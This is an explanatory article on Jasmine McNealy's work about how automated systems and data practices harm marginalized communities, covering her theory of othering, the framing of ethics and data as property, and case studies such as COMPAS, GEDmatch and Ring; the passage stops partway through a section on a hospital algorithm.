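# Jasmine McNealy on algorithmic harms to marginalized and vulnerable communities

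## McNealy's argument that technology amplifies existing inequality

Jasmine McNealy is an attorney and social scientist at the University of Florida who studies how information technology affects marginalized and vulnerable communities. Her central claim is that automated systems widen existing social inequalities. The profile *Jasmine McNealy*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, lists a law degree, a doctorate in mass communication with an emphasis in media law, and a professorship in media production, management and technology. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society, says she focuses particularly on privacy, surveillance and data governance, which is the set of rules, institutions and practices that determine how organizations collect, use, share and protect data.

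### What counts as algorithmic harm

Algorithmic harm is damage to people's lives that results from deploying and operating an automated system. Much of the debate concerns automated decision systems, software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as whether to grant them bail, a loan or a job interview. This definition of harm follows Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), whose *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and placed harm in people's "adverse lived experiences" of a working system, rather than in its code. They use "marginalized communities" for groups that face structural forms of social exclusion. They found that the literature agreed fairly well on some kinds of harm, such as unfair allocation of resources or products that work worse for some groups, but used overlapping terms and inconsistent definitions for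 others.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) report in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. Those that do usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined it as a setback to a person's interests that leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Feinberg also distinguished harms from wrongs, which are unjust treatment. For example, software that justifiably picks an employee for a layoff harms him without wronging him. Philosophers have disputed the test of whether someone is left worse off, partly because it fails to count a harm that happens to prevent a greater one.

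McNealy does not define harm or wrong in the essay that sets out her position. She writes of "disparate impacts", the heavier burdens that a neutral-looking rule or tool places on one group, and treats them as unjust. Most of her argument needs no fuller definition, but the omission matters when deciding what the software should be compared with.

### Othering, and three ways technology amplifies it

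McNealy makes this argument in *Amplifying "Otherness"* (2020), a short essay for a collection on racial equality and information technology from two centers at the University of California, Los Angeles. The essay starts from *The Problem of Othering* (2016), by john a. powell and Stephen Menendian, who define othering as the "dynamics, processes, and structures" that produce marginality and persistent inequality along lines of group identity, including race, religion, sex, class and disability. They are concerned with lasting exclusion based on group membership, not the passing discomfort of being badly dressed for an occasion. They propose belonging as the alternative, a society in which everyone is welcome and feels welcome.

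McNealy accepts this diagnosis and adds a claim about technology, which she says amplifies othering through neglect, exclusion and disinformation.

McNealy uses "neglect" to mean making, using or deploying technology without regard for its effects on communities "different than the imagined audience". This is sometimes unintentional. Developers build the values of their own culture and politics into a product and overlook communities they don't have in view. Because no one asks how the product will affect people in those communities, the effects aren't discovered before release.

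McNealy considers intentional neglect "more insidious" because the people responsible know the impact and go ahead anyway. Her example is software that guides pretrial and sentencing decisions in American courts. Developers train it on records that reflect racism in the criminal justice system. She writes that the companies know this and continue to sell the software to state and local governments, which use it on their own constituents. She names no vendor and cites no internal documents or figures to support this charge. Her argument rests on the inference that sellers could hardly have been unaware of the bias in such data by 2020, when it was being publicly discussed.

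McNealy distinguishes two kinds of neglect but concludes that a discriminatory impact should not be acceptable in either case. The essay offers little argument for this conclusion, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct. A defendant who stays in jail because of a skewed score loses the same weeks whether the programmer was careless or cynical. The programmer's intent affects how much blame they deserve, but not whether the score was fair. In an interview that her college published in September 2020 as *Dr. Jasmine McNealy*, she also says that developers should ask, from the first idea onward, who "could ever possibly be touched" by a product and what they owe those people. If they have that duty, not having asked is a poor excuse. In terms of Feinberg's distinction, which McNealy does not use, an unintended harm can still be a wrong when the maker neglected such a duty.

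A system trained on past decisions about loans, interviews or university places will tend to favor applicants who resemble the people who got them. Its scores then continue to exclude groups that institutions once kept out. McNealy names lending, hiring, and admission to graduate and professional schools as examples, along with the courts.

Disinformation can spread hostility toward a group without software judging any individual. Manipulators hide where a false message came from and persuade people with large followings to repeat it, so the hostility reaches far more people than the manipulators could have reached alone. McNealy cites the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, and campaigns around elections in Kenya, Brazil and the United States. She also points to deepfakes, fabricated recordings that make people appear to say or do things they never did.

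The Myanmar case shows what McNealy means by amplification. In 2016, powell and Menendian had already described how the violence that broke out in 2012 and the denial of full citizenship had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya from their homes. Social media did not create that hatred, and McNealy's essay does not estimate how much it added. The example also stretches her category, since a propagandist who sets out to inflame hatred is hardly neglecting the effects on the target. In all three examples, though, technology makes a social division worse.

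### Why biased tools stay in use

McNealy observes that by 2020, developers, scholars and journalists knew about the biases in these systems, but institutions kept adopting the systems. She suggests that persuasive framing may be part of the reason. Framing makes some aspects of a thing more salient than others, so that an audience chooses a convenient interpretation.

She worked the idea out a year later in *Framing and Language of Ethics* (2021). The article concerns "emphasis frames", which steer an audience by choosing what content to include. (Researchers contrast these with equivalency frames, where the same information appears in different but logically equal wording.) A full frame can define an issue, identify its origin, evaluate its causes and effects, and offer a remedy. McNealy's method is to take an organization's public description of a technology and look for the missing parts.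 She examines three common frames:

| Frame | Her example | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Amazon's marketing of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, as fast and accurate | How Amazon trained the system, and the effect of errors on marginalized groups |
| Property | Detroit's Project Green Light, which streams video from cameras at businesses to the police | That the "data" are people, and that police used facial recognition on the video |
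| User-centeredness | Boston's redesign of a website for finding neighborhood services | Residents who lack a connection, or who stay away for fear of surveillance |

The claim of neutrality matters most to her larger argument, because a buyer who believes a tool is free of values has no reason to ask whose values went into it. She counters Amazon's description with research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that facial analysis software was less accurate for darker-skinned women and traced the problem to training images of mostly lighter-skinned faces. Their study examined software that classifies faces by gender, so it applies only by analogy to a product that matches identities. It is still a good reason to ask Amazon for error rates by group, the kind of information McNealy finds missing.

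Describing data as property affects an organization's early decisions about what to collect. If the police treat a passerby on a Detroit sidewalk as a data point that somebody owns, they can discuss storage and access without discussing her. McNealy also objects that American property law long denied Native Americans their land and treated enslaved Africans as property, which makes it a questionable source of protection for their descendants.

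The Boston case is the mildest of the three and comes closest to what she had called neglect. She commends the city for testing the site with residents but objects that "user" means someone already able and willing to use it. Designers commonly work from personas, invented profiles of a typical customer, which tell them nothing about people who never open the site. Ben Green, who edited the journal issue in which the article appeared, told Hendrix (2022), in *Critical Perspectives on Ethics in Technology*, that McNealy shows how words like "users" can sound ethical while obscuring deeper political questions.

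McNealy divides corporate codes of ethics into regulatory codes, which an organization enforces with sanctions; educational codes, which explain their rules with commentary; and aspirational codes, which state ideals. Technology companies mostly write aspirational codes. Google's old motto, "Don't be evil," did not define evil and gave the public no way to hold the company to it.

This evidence comes from McNealy's close reading of a few texts she selected. It shows what the texts omit, but not whether the omissions persuaded anyone. She did not survey procurement officers or test how readers respond to different descriptions, and a city might keep a biased tool because it is cheap or because its contract has four years left. McNealy acknowledges some of this in the college interview, where she says people "double down" on flawed systems because they believe technology is neutral, which depends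 on framing, but also because they like efficiency, which does not.

### Starting "at a deficit"

In the same interview, McNealy says that anyone who begins by asking how to make a technology equitable, or fair to different groups, is "starting already at a deficit", because the technology reflects the society around it, the people who made it, the institutions they work in and the data behind it. She says developers should find out what system a tool will enter, try to repair that system, and repair the tool "to a lesser extent".

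In a hypothetical example, two men behave identically, but one lives in a heavily patrolled area and has three arrests, while the other has none. A bail tool trained on arrest records rates the first man the greater risk. Engineers can correct every misspelled name and duplicate entry in the file without changing his score, because the arrests really happened. If his score is an error, it comes from where the police patrolled. Adjusting the model for uneven policing might help him, but the patrols would keep producing the same records.

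Throughout McNealy's argument, an inequality is "structural" when the ordinary running of institutions produces it, through laws, records, budgets and habits, so it would persist even if every openly prejudiced official left. She still holds companies responsible for what they sell and governments for what they buy. In *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, a report to the United Nations as its special rapporteur on racism, Achiume (2020) similarly examined the "structural and institutional dimensions" of discrimination in the design and use of technology. Shelby and colleagues also conclude that technical fixes alone cannot remedy harms with partly social causes.

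A tool that merely reflects an unequal society would leave it as unequal as before, so the claim that technology amplifies inequality needs a further mechanism. McNealy supplies one in the interview, where she says that inserting technology makes the problem worse because people take it to be neutral. On that account, the extra damage comes from misplaced trust, because officials who might have questioned a colleague's hunch defer to a number. This is plausible, but neither the essay nor the interview tests whether officials behave this way.

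### Bans and broader laws

Because McNealy believes technology amplifies existing inequality, she welcomes bans on particular uses of it and praises the campaigns that ended government use of facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts. In the interview she goes further and tells developers that if a product still hurts some groups after several rounds of redesign, "maybe that product shouldn't be made", even if it would benefit other people.

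McNealy doubts that laws about single technologies can change othering. She expects more from passing, strengthening and enforcing laws on voting rights, gender equity, fair pay, and privacy and data governance. A ban on one tool leaves the underlying inequality in place, and the next tool can reproduce it. A fair pay law would eventually change the income data used to train lending models, though this is an inference, since McNealy does not trace how any particular statute would alter any particular system. The change could take decades because models learn from old records, which strengthens the case for bans as protection in the meantime.

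The 2021 article adds a narrower tool, the power American regulators already have to punish companies for deceptive commercial claims. McNealy argues that this power should cover public statements about ethics when they influence whether people adopt a product. She leaves the details to later research. Presumably, the vaguer the promise, the harder it would be to prove that a company broke it.

### Would a biased human be worse?

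McNealy acknowledges that sellers "touted" these systems as a way around the bias of human judges, so indifference alone does not explain why governments bought them. She also accepts powell and Menendian's point that unconscious bias is a common human failing. A critic can therefore accept nearly everything she says about biased data and still prefer the software to human judges.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges wrongly detain 30 of every 100 defendants from a marginalized community and 10 of every 100 other defendants, and that a tool would cut those figures to 20 and 8. The tool is plainly biased, but both groups do better with it. On Feinberg's comparative test, it harms neither group as a whole, although some individuals whom a judge would have released might now go to jail. It would be a mistake to say that this tool amplifies inequality. McNealy's essay never compares outcomes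 with and without such tools, and her evidence concerns bias in the tools, so it cannot settle whether they amplify inequality.

A reply can be inferred from McNealy's premises, though she has not made it in these terms. She judges a system by its discriminatory impact, and a tool that wrongly jails one group at two and a half times the rate of another fails that standard, however bad the judges were. Diberardino and colleagues note that a person can be wronged without being harmed, which leaves room for this view. Comparing the tool with the judges also treats the court as fixed. McNealy would first ask why the court wrongly detains so many people, and a city that has just paid for a "neutral" solution may stop asking. If that happens, the tool should be compared with the reform it displaced.

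The strength of the reply depends on whether reform was ever possible. If a court can change nothing else this year, and has sound evidence that the tool would wrongly detain fewer people in every group, McNealy's premises give it little reason to keep relying on its judges instead. They give it better reasons to publish the tool's error rates by group and set a date for reconsidering it.

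## Legal analysis of harms that spread beyond one person

In her legal work, McNealy looks beyond direct harms, such as a biased bail score hurting a defendant, to people who appear in records that somebody else supplied. Examples include the cousin of someone who took a DNA test and a pedestrian who walks past a neighbor's doorbell camera. Nobody asked these people for consent, a problem she attributes partly to the habit of calling data someone's property.

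### The case against data as property

McNealy made the argument in a January 2020 talk at Data & Society, a research institute. *An Ecological Approach to Data Governance* (McNealy, 2020) starts from the first lesson of a property course, that ownership is a "bundle of rights" which the state protects. An owner may use a thing, cultivate it if it is land, and keep other people out. These rights are rules about what other people may do. Phrases like "my data" imply that data is owned in this way, and that a record is a single object with a single owner.

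Property law also has a rule of capture, which gives certain things to whoever takes possession first. If two people chase a fox, the one who catches it owns it. The same rule lets a landowner drill into a pool of oil that lies under several properties and pump out all of it, owing the neighbors nothing. Data, too, are useful only after someone has captured them. If the law treated data like oil, a company would own whatever it collected first and owe nothing to the people the data describe. Capture is only one possible rule, however, and a legislature that created property in data could give those people the first claim.

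McNealy also objects on historical grounds that property in the United States has never been open to everyone, a point she raised again in her 2021 article on framing. In the talk, she mentions Native Americans and enslaved Africans, as well as women, to whom the law denied rights over both property and themselves. She draws on the legal scholar Cheryl Harris, who argues in "Whiteness as Property" that American law protected the advantages of being white as a kind of property. McNealy sees a trace of this in research methods classes, where students learn to code men and white people as zero, so everyone else is treated as a deviation from the default.

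The Constitution allows the government to take even a secure owner's property through eminent domain if it pays just compensation. Regulation can also restrict an owner so heavily that it amounts to a taking, even though the owner keeps possession. McNealy concludes that property rights offer weaker protection than people imagine when they ask to own their data.

### Networked data and the four levels

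McNealy's main objection to treating data as property is that it ignores the other people a record involves. She defines data as "a networked representation or observation". A DNA profile, for example, represents both the person who gave the sample and that person's relatives. A record also carries labels, context and biases, because somebody decided what to collect, from whom and how to categorize it. It gains more of these as it moves between organizations.

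McNealy developed this definition from one by the information scholar Christine Borgman, who describes data as representations that researchers use as evidence. McNealy found Borgman's definition too narrow because banks and police departments also use data, and because it omits the network.

Her "ecological approach" is a proposal to govern data by examining the relationships, institutions and social conditions around them. It has four levels:

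- The microsystem is the record itself, such as a DNA profile.
- The mesosystem is the set of relationships connected to the record, such as the relatives whom the profile helps to identify.
- The exosystem contains formal and informal institutions, including police departments, the media and civil society groups.
- The macrosystem is the political, economic, legal and social environment in which all of this happens.

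The vocabulary comes from developmental psychology. In a later essay, McNealy cites Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied how children develop within nested social settings. She places a record at the center, where he placed a person.

McNealy told her audience that a diagram of nested circles was too tidy and instead showed a photograph of a rainy street in Shanghai, where people, signs, shops and laws affect one another at once. Looking at these relationships helps identify people whom a privacy policy overlooks, but it is less useful for deciding between them because it doesn't establish which of the relevant relationships should prevail when they conflict.

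### How a cousin's DNA exposed a suspect

GEDmatch is a website where people upload DNA results to look for relatives. In April 2018, California police arrested Joseph James DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer", after comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles on genealogy sites. McNealy points out that the killer had not joined the database, but his cousin had. She asks what ownership rights people have when a relative's upload exposes them.

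Later reporting supports McNealy's point but corrects some details. She says GEDmatch had cooperated with the police, but the site told its users that police had not approached it, according to Scientific American's *The Golden State Killer Case Was Cracked with a Genealogy Web Site*. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that investigators could search the site without a warrant.

Investigators also searched databases other than GEDmatch. *Tracking Down Invisible Killers* (Berghaus, 2026) reports that searches on GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA turned up third and fourth cousins. The breakthrough match was a second cousin on another commercial site, MyHeritage. FamilyTreeDNA had denied involvement in 2018, but Berghaus says its laboratory converted the crime-scene sample into a searchable profile. Paige St. John, a Los Angeles Times reporter, found from interviews and court records that investigators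 had covertly searched private DNA at two companies despite the companies' privacy policies. This strengthens McNealy's argument, since even customers who relied on a company's privacy policy could expose their relatives.

The search shows how one person's DNA profile can help identify even distant relatives. First cousins share about 12.5 percent of their DNA, and each further degree divides that by four, so second cousins share about 3 percent. According to Berghaus, an average person has around 20 second cousins and more than 100 third cousins. Investigators traced the matching cousins back to the great-grandparents they shared with the killer, then used birth, marriage and census records to trace later generations, which led them to six men. A DNA test predicted blue eyes, which only DeAngelo had, and samples from his car handle and a discarded tissue confirmed the match. The other five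 men had come under investigation largely because of who their relatives were.

This is harder to call a harm. Steve Kramer, an FBI lawyer on the case, told Berghaus that the earlier investigation put 8,000 people under surveillance, while the genealogical search took 63 days and required no interrogations. The method has since helped clear more than 1,600 cases. GEDmatch shows that DNA data are networked, but it doesn't show that using the network was wrong. McNealy's approach needs another test, such as the seriousness of the crime, to distinguish this search from a search for a shoplifter.

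Her definition does expose a weakness in the usual legal defense of such searches. Graham Strong, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Berghaus that these searches ordinarily raise no problem under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Customers give their DNA to a company voluntarily, and courts have held that people can't expect privacy in what they choose to share with a third party. But the cousin, not DeAngelo or the other five men, shared the DNA. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for cell phone location records, partly because people need a phone to live a modern life. People have even less choice about having relatives whose DNA partly matches their own.

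The reforms that followed still rely on individual choice. FamilyTreeDNA and GEDmatch now let each customer decide whether police may search their profile in violent crime cases, while MyHeritage has closed its database to police. A customer who opts in makes the choice for the whole family. Opting out may not keep a profile from police. McNealy notes that news reports in November 2019 revealed that a Florida judge had given a police officer access to the entire GEDmatch database, including the profiles of users who had not agreed to police searches.

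### A passer-by on a doorbell video

McNealy suspects the GEDmatch case caused alarm because many people could imagine themselves in it. Her other example, Amazon's Ring doorbell camera, concerns people who get less sympathy. The camera records sound and video when it detects motion, and she says its view reaches almost 30 feet into the street. Owners can post clips on the Neighbors app or send them to the police.

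Suppose a man walks home past one of these cameras at night. McNealy's ecological approach asks four questions about the recording.

The first is who is represented. The clip shows the man, but under a property frame it belongs to the homeowner, and Ring's terms of service give the company a permanent license to use it. The man has no say, so he is one of the people outside the imagined audience whom McNealy described in her account of neglect.

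McNealy next asks what purpose the video serves. The homeowner may have wanted to catch package thieves, but the clip can end up as entertainment or advertising. She showed a sponsored post in which Ring asked people in one zip code whether they recognized a woman in a video, although the woman had not been convicted of any crime.

The third question is which institutions are involved and what effects they have. The institutions here are Amazon, the police and the news media, which broadcast doorbell videos. McNealy wrote that up to 400 law enforcement agencies were working with Ring in early 2020. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen put the number at more than 1,300 in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021).

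Finally, McNealy asks about the political and social environment. Viljoen's hypothetical Ring example helps illustrate this. A homeowner, Alice, has a camera that records both her white neighbor, Beatrice, and her Black neighbor, Cara. Cara faces a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence from police or other neighbors, though Viljoen does not estimate how much greater.

If the homeowner finds the man suspicious and sends the clip to the police, the immediate damage is that a stranger has connected him with a crime. He may have to explain himself to an officer. McNealy cites a news report that many of the videos police received showed people just walking by. Keeping the clip does the lasting damage. She says police could store Ring video forever and share it with anyone they liked. The clip might help train facial recognition software, or permanently link the man's face with criminal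 activity. She presents these as possibilities and does not document a case.

Ring's arrangements with police have changed since the talk. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) reports that the company ended warrantless footage requests. In 2025, Ring announced a partnership with Flock Safety, a police surveillance company, but canceled it in February 2026 after a public outcry. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign against the cameras, says that Ring still has a partnership with Axon, another police supplier, and has added facial recognition. Police can still ask owners for footage through a feature called Community Requests, which Consumer Reports lists among the settings owners can adjust. Departments also continue to join the Neighbors app. *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (Raflik, 2026) reported that one in Wisconsin joined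 that August.

The most important change is a new default encryption system, which Ring planned to introduce in phases from September 2026. The system deletes Ring's copy of a video's keys after 24 hours. TechSpot reports that, for customers with the system, Ring will answer valid legal demands with account information and encrypted files. PPC Land (2026) noted that Ring gave no date for completing the rollout.

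This largely stops Ring from giving videos to the police, but it doesn't stop the homeowner. Amazon promises customers "full control of your videos", which treats the videos as property, the framing McNealy criticizes. The man in the clip has no key, while the owner can still post the clip or give it to an officer.

### How damage accumulates

A record can do more damage each time somebody copies it. Suppose a homeowner labels a clip of a man walking by "suspicious" and sends it to neighbors and the police. They get the label but little of the context. They aren't told, for example, that he walks that way every night. Deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. If an officer later stops him because of the clip, the stop creates another record, which can make the next suspicion seem more justified even though he has done nothing new.

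This sequence is an inference from McNealy's account, which includes most of its steps. In *Sonic Privacy*, a 2022 essay on the law of recorded sound, McNealy says that recording turns a brief encounter into a permanent part of a dataset "available for multiple uses". Organizations may store data before they know what they want it for, then sell access to others. She also notes that lenders have used zip codes to predict whether people will repay loans, often to the detriment of residents of lower-income areas. Where people live then affects their finances even if they have never missed a payment.

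Viljoen says privacy risk "accumulates and grows over time" as companies combine data and find new uses for it. People who tagged friends in online photos in 2009 could not have known that companies working with the police would use the photos for facial recognition in 2019. Neither she nor McNealy follows one person through repeated uses of a record, so their work explains how harm could build up but does not show how often it does.

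"Cumulative harm" is a summary of McNealy's view, and she does not use the phrase in the talk or in *Sonic Privacy*. In writing about data, the term "cumulative disadvantage" is associated with the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, who applied it to how a poor statistical assessment in one area of life can lead to worse treatment in others. *Sonic Privacy* cites an earlier article by Gandy, but for the separate point that people value privacy more when they feel less control over their information.

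### Would stronger property rights help?

After the talk, Sareeta Amrute, an anthropologist and then Data & Society's director of research, asked McNealy what she would say to someone who accepted her critique but wanted to strengthen property rights. McNealy replied that property rights would restrict how people relate to representations of themselves and would let the government take their data through eminent domain.

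The point about eminent domain is weak. Police searched GEDmatch without a warrant, whereas a government that takes property has to pay for it, so an owner would at least have a claim to compensation. The idea that property limits people makes more sense when they sell, because someone who sold all rights to images of her face might have no say in what the buyer did with them.

McNealy gave a better answer in her own talk. Suppose two cousins each own their DNA data outright. If one sells hers, she also sells information about the other, but if the other can block the sale, the first doesn't fully own her data. Strengthening each cousin's rights would only worsen the conflict.

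That argument defeats exclusive individual ownership, but property can take other forms. Simana (2023), in *Genetic Property Governance*, agrees that American law is wrong to let only one party own a person's genome. She would treat the genome as a commons in which several parties have legitimate interests, and reconcile those interests through proportionality and reasonableness. Roberts (2018), in *Progressive Genetic Ownership*, favors "progressive property" for genetic data, which she thinks suits objects that raise moral and distributive concerns. McNealy's bundle of rights is compatible with these proposals because different people can hold different rights in the same thing. But someone would still have to weigh the interests of the customer, the relatives and the police, and calling them all property owners wouldn't make the weighing much easier.

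Viljoen objects to individual ownership for other reasons. Payment would encourage people to share more data, including data that expose others, and those who most need the money would face the most pressure to sell.

Her theory distinguishes the "vertical" relation between someone and the company that collects their data from "horizontal" relations among people whom the data connect. In one example, Adam, a former gang member, willingly posts a photograph of his tattoo. A company uses the photograph to develop recognition software, and police detain Ben, who isn't in the photograph or related to Adam, because he has the same tattoo.

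McNealy's examples involve people whom a record shows or helps to identify. Viljoen's theory also covers anyone who shares a relevant feature with the person in the record, so it better explains automated decision systems, such as those that assess a loan applicant based on what earlier borrowers did. McNealy's definition could include these cases, because she says networked data allow predictions about relationships, but she doesn't develop them in the talk.

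### Consent, hearing and listening

If a record involves many people, one person's consent can't protect them all. *Sonic Privacy* makes this argument about sound, including voices, heartbeats and signals humans can't hear. McNealy also accepts other scholars' findings that consent often doesn't protect even the person who gives it, because the control it offers is illusory or the choice is coerced. She therefore rejects consent waivers and opt-outs as the basis for a law.

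Her alternative begins by distinguishing hearing, which is passively encountering a sound, from listening, which is actively collecting and processing it for a purpose. A doorbell camera listens in this sense to the man walking past, while a neighbor at an open window only hears him. She draws on cases such as *Sanders v. ABC*, in which a reporter took a job as a telephone psychic and secretly recorded her co-workers. The California Supreme Court held that people could reasonably expect not to be recorded even where colleagues might overhear them.

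Four considerations support stricter rules for listening. First, organizations look for data even when they have no planned use for them. Second, a sound made in public can reveal things its maker would not expect anyone to infer. Third, recording makes the sound permanent. Fourth, an organization's interest in profit or efficiency often conflicts with people's wish to remain obscure. The technology can also be surprisingly revealing; McNealy cites researchers who identified people from vibrations in their fingers with 97.16 percent accuracy.

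The distinction works less well when the person recording has little power. A bystander who films a police stop also collects data actively and for a purpose. McNealy directs her framework at organizations and wants to preserve public uses of data for research and government, but she gives no rule for the bystander.

For policy, she wants lawmakers to specify which kinds of collection are permissible and to prevent data collected for one purpose from being used freely for another. Her model is a 2020 draft bill by Senator Sherrod Brown, the Data Accountability and Transparency Act. It would have:

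- banned the collection of personal data unless the law allowed it;
- prohibited organizations from keeping data longer than a permitted purpose strictly required;
- prohibited the use of personal data for discrimination;
- required organizations to audit their algorithms and report on them;
- created a federal agency to write and enforce the rules.

McNealy would also like an authority, advised by community groups, to evaluate organizations' data practices. She concedes that her hope for a life with minimal surveillance is "probably" utopian.

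Rules like these could protect the man on the sidewalk without requiring him to read the privacy policy of someone else's doorbell. Much would depend on which purposes the law permitted. A law that allowed searches for violent criminals would probably have allowed the search that found DeAngelo, and one that allowed collection for "public safety" could cover almost any Ring video.

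## Observed cases in courts, hiring, health care and rural areas

McNealy mostly supports her claims by citing systems that other people investigated. Others have measured how court, hiring or hospital software treats different groups, and their studies test her argument because they quantify practices she describes in general terms. The best-known studies date from 2016 to 2019 and describe the software of that period.

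### Risk scores in a Florida county

In her 2020 essay, McNealy objects to software that guides pretrial and sentencing decisions but names no product. The most closely studied product is COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters at the nonprofit newsroom tested it.

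The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, which relied on COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records and counted a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years. A score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, counted as a flag. For the 7,214 defendants with two years of records, the results by race were:

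| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among people arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased based on the first two rows. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not. The reporters also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

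Northpointe relied on the third row and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. By ProPublica's summary, the company considered the test unbiased because it predicted equally well for both races. The researchers Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalyzed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the criminal justice institute where Bechtel worked.

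*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their two-year sample, which inflated the share of reoffenders from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes how often a flag proves right, the measure Northpointe preferred, but does not clear the tool, because it has little effect on the error rates in the first two rows.

ProPublica also cited a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 risk assessments used in the United States. In most cases, they found only one or two American studies of whether the tool worked, often conducted by its own developers. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of American research on whether the scores were racially biased. These findings fit McNealy's charge of neglect, that makers never ask how a product will affect people outside their view. They give less support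 to her stronger charge that companies knew of the harm and sold the software anyway. Northpointe disputed that its product was biased, and it had a serious statistical argument.

### Why the two sides could both be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained the dispute by proving that two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Predictive parity means that a flag is right equally often in each group. Error rate balance means that the tool wrongly flags the same share of people who will not reoffend in each group, and misses the same share of those who will. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards.

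Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60 percent of its flags are correct in each. In the first group, 50 of 100 people reoffend, and the tool flags 30 of them. Those 30 are 60 percent of its flags, so it flags 50 people in total. The other 20 are among the 50 people who do not reoffend, which makes the false positive rate 40 percent.

In the second group, 20 of 100 people reoffend. The tool flags 20 people, 12 of whom reoffend, so 8 flags are wrong. Those 8 people are 10 percent of the 80 who do not reoffend. People who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in the first group, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

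Chouldechova's general formula is:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If PPV is equal across groups but p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. In the Broward data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable once the flags were about equally reliable. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance with a higher cutoff for a flag than ProPublica's, which critics had said was too low.

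A county could equalize the false positive rates by using a different cutoff for each race, but a flag would then indicate different levels of risk for Black and white defendants. Replacing the software with a judge does not remove the problem, because the formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two risk groups and sometimes makes mistakes.

Even a conscientious programmer would face the same arithmetic, so unequal error rates do not show carelessness, though a reader might infer it from McNealy's essay. But McNealy judges a system by its impact, and Chouldechova calculates how error rates lead to that impact. Suppose a flag adds 30 days in jail. In the example above, people who would not have reoffended spend an average of 12 extra days in jail if they belong to the first group and 3 if they belong to the second. The nine-day gap depends on the penalty as well as the error rates,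 so a court that responded to a flag with a reminder call about the hearing date would do much less damage with the same scores.

ProPublica's figures show who was wrongly flagged, but not how many people went to jail as a result, because ProPublica measured the scores and did not track what judges did with them.

### Hiring software

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the standard example of software that learns to prefer applicants who resemble the people an employer already hired. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon engineers had been building the tool since 2014 and had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers removed those penalties but could not be sure the software would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded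 the team.

Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Nobody has shown that the tool kept a particular woman from getting a job. The case supports McNealy's claim about how past decisions shape a model, but it is a weak example of neglect, because Amazon looked for the bias, found it and abandoned the product.

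More recent disputes concern software that employers do use. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join, but did not decide whether the tools had treated anyone unfairly.

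McNealy considers the lawsuit important mainly for the information it could uncover. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Without a court order or a legal duty to publish results, only the vendor and the employer have the records that would reveal a pattern.

An experiment from the same year came closer to testing her idea of amplification, that people trust technology too readily. Wilson and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favored one race, participants followed them up to 90 percent of the time.

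This is the deference McNealy describes, and the study compares it with unaided choices, which her essay does not. However, the participants were online volunteers judging invented candidates. Professional recruiters filling a real vacancy might be more careful, or they might be busier and therefore less careful.

### A hospital algorithm and its repair

In health care, a high score can bring help instead of a penalty, so an algorithm harms the people it overlooks. McNealy's college, the UF College of Journalism and Communications, quoted her in *Addressing AI Impact on Communities of Color* (2021). The college's writers, not McNealy, brought in the leading study on the subject by citing a news report about it in *Nature*.

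*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), examined a commercial algorithm that a large teaching hospital used to choose patients for a program offering extra care to people with complex needs. The hospital automatically considered patients who scored in the top 3 percent. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, so they could check how sick people with the same score really were.

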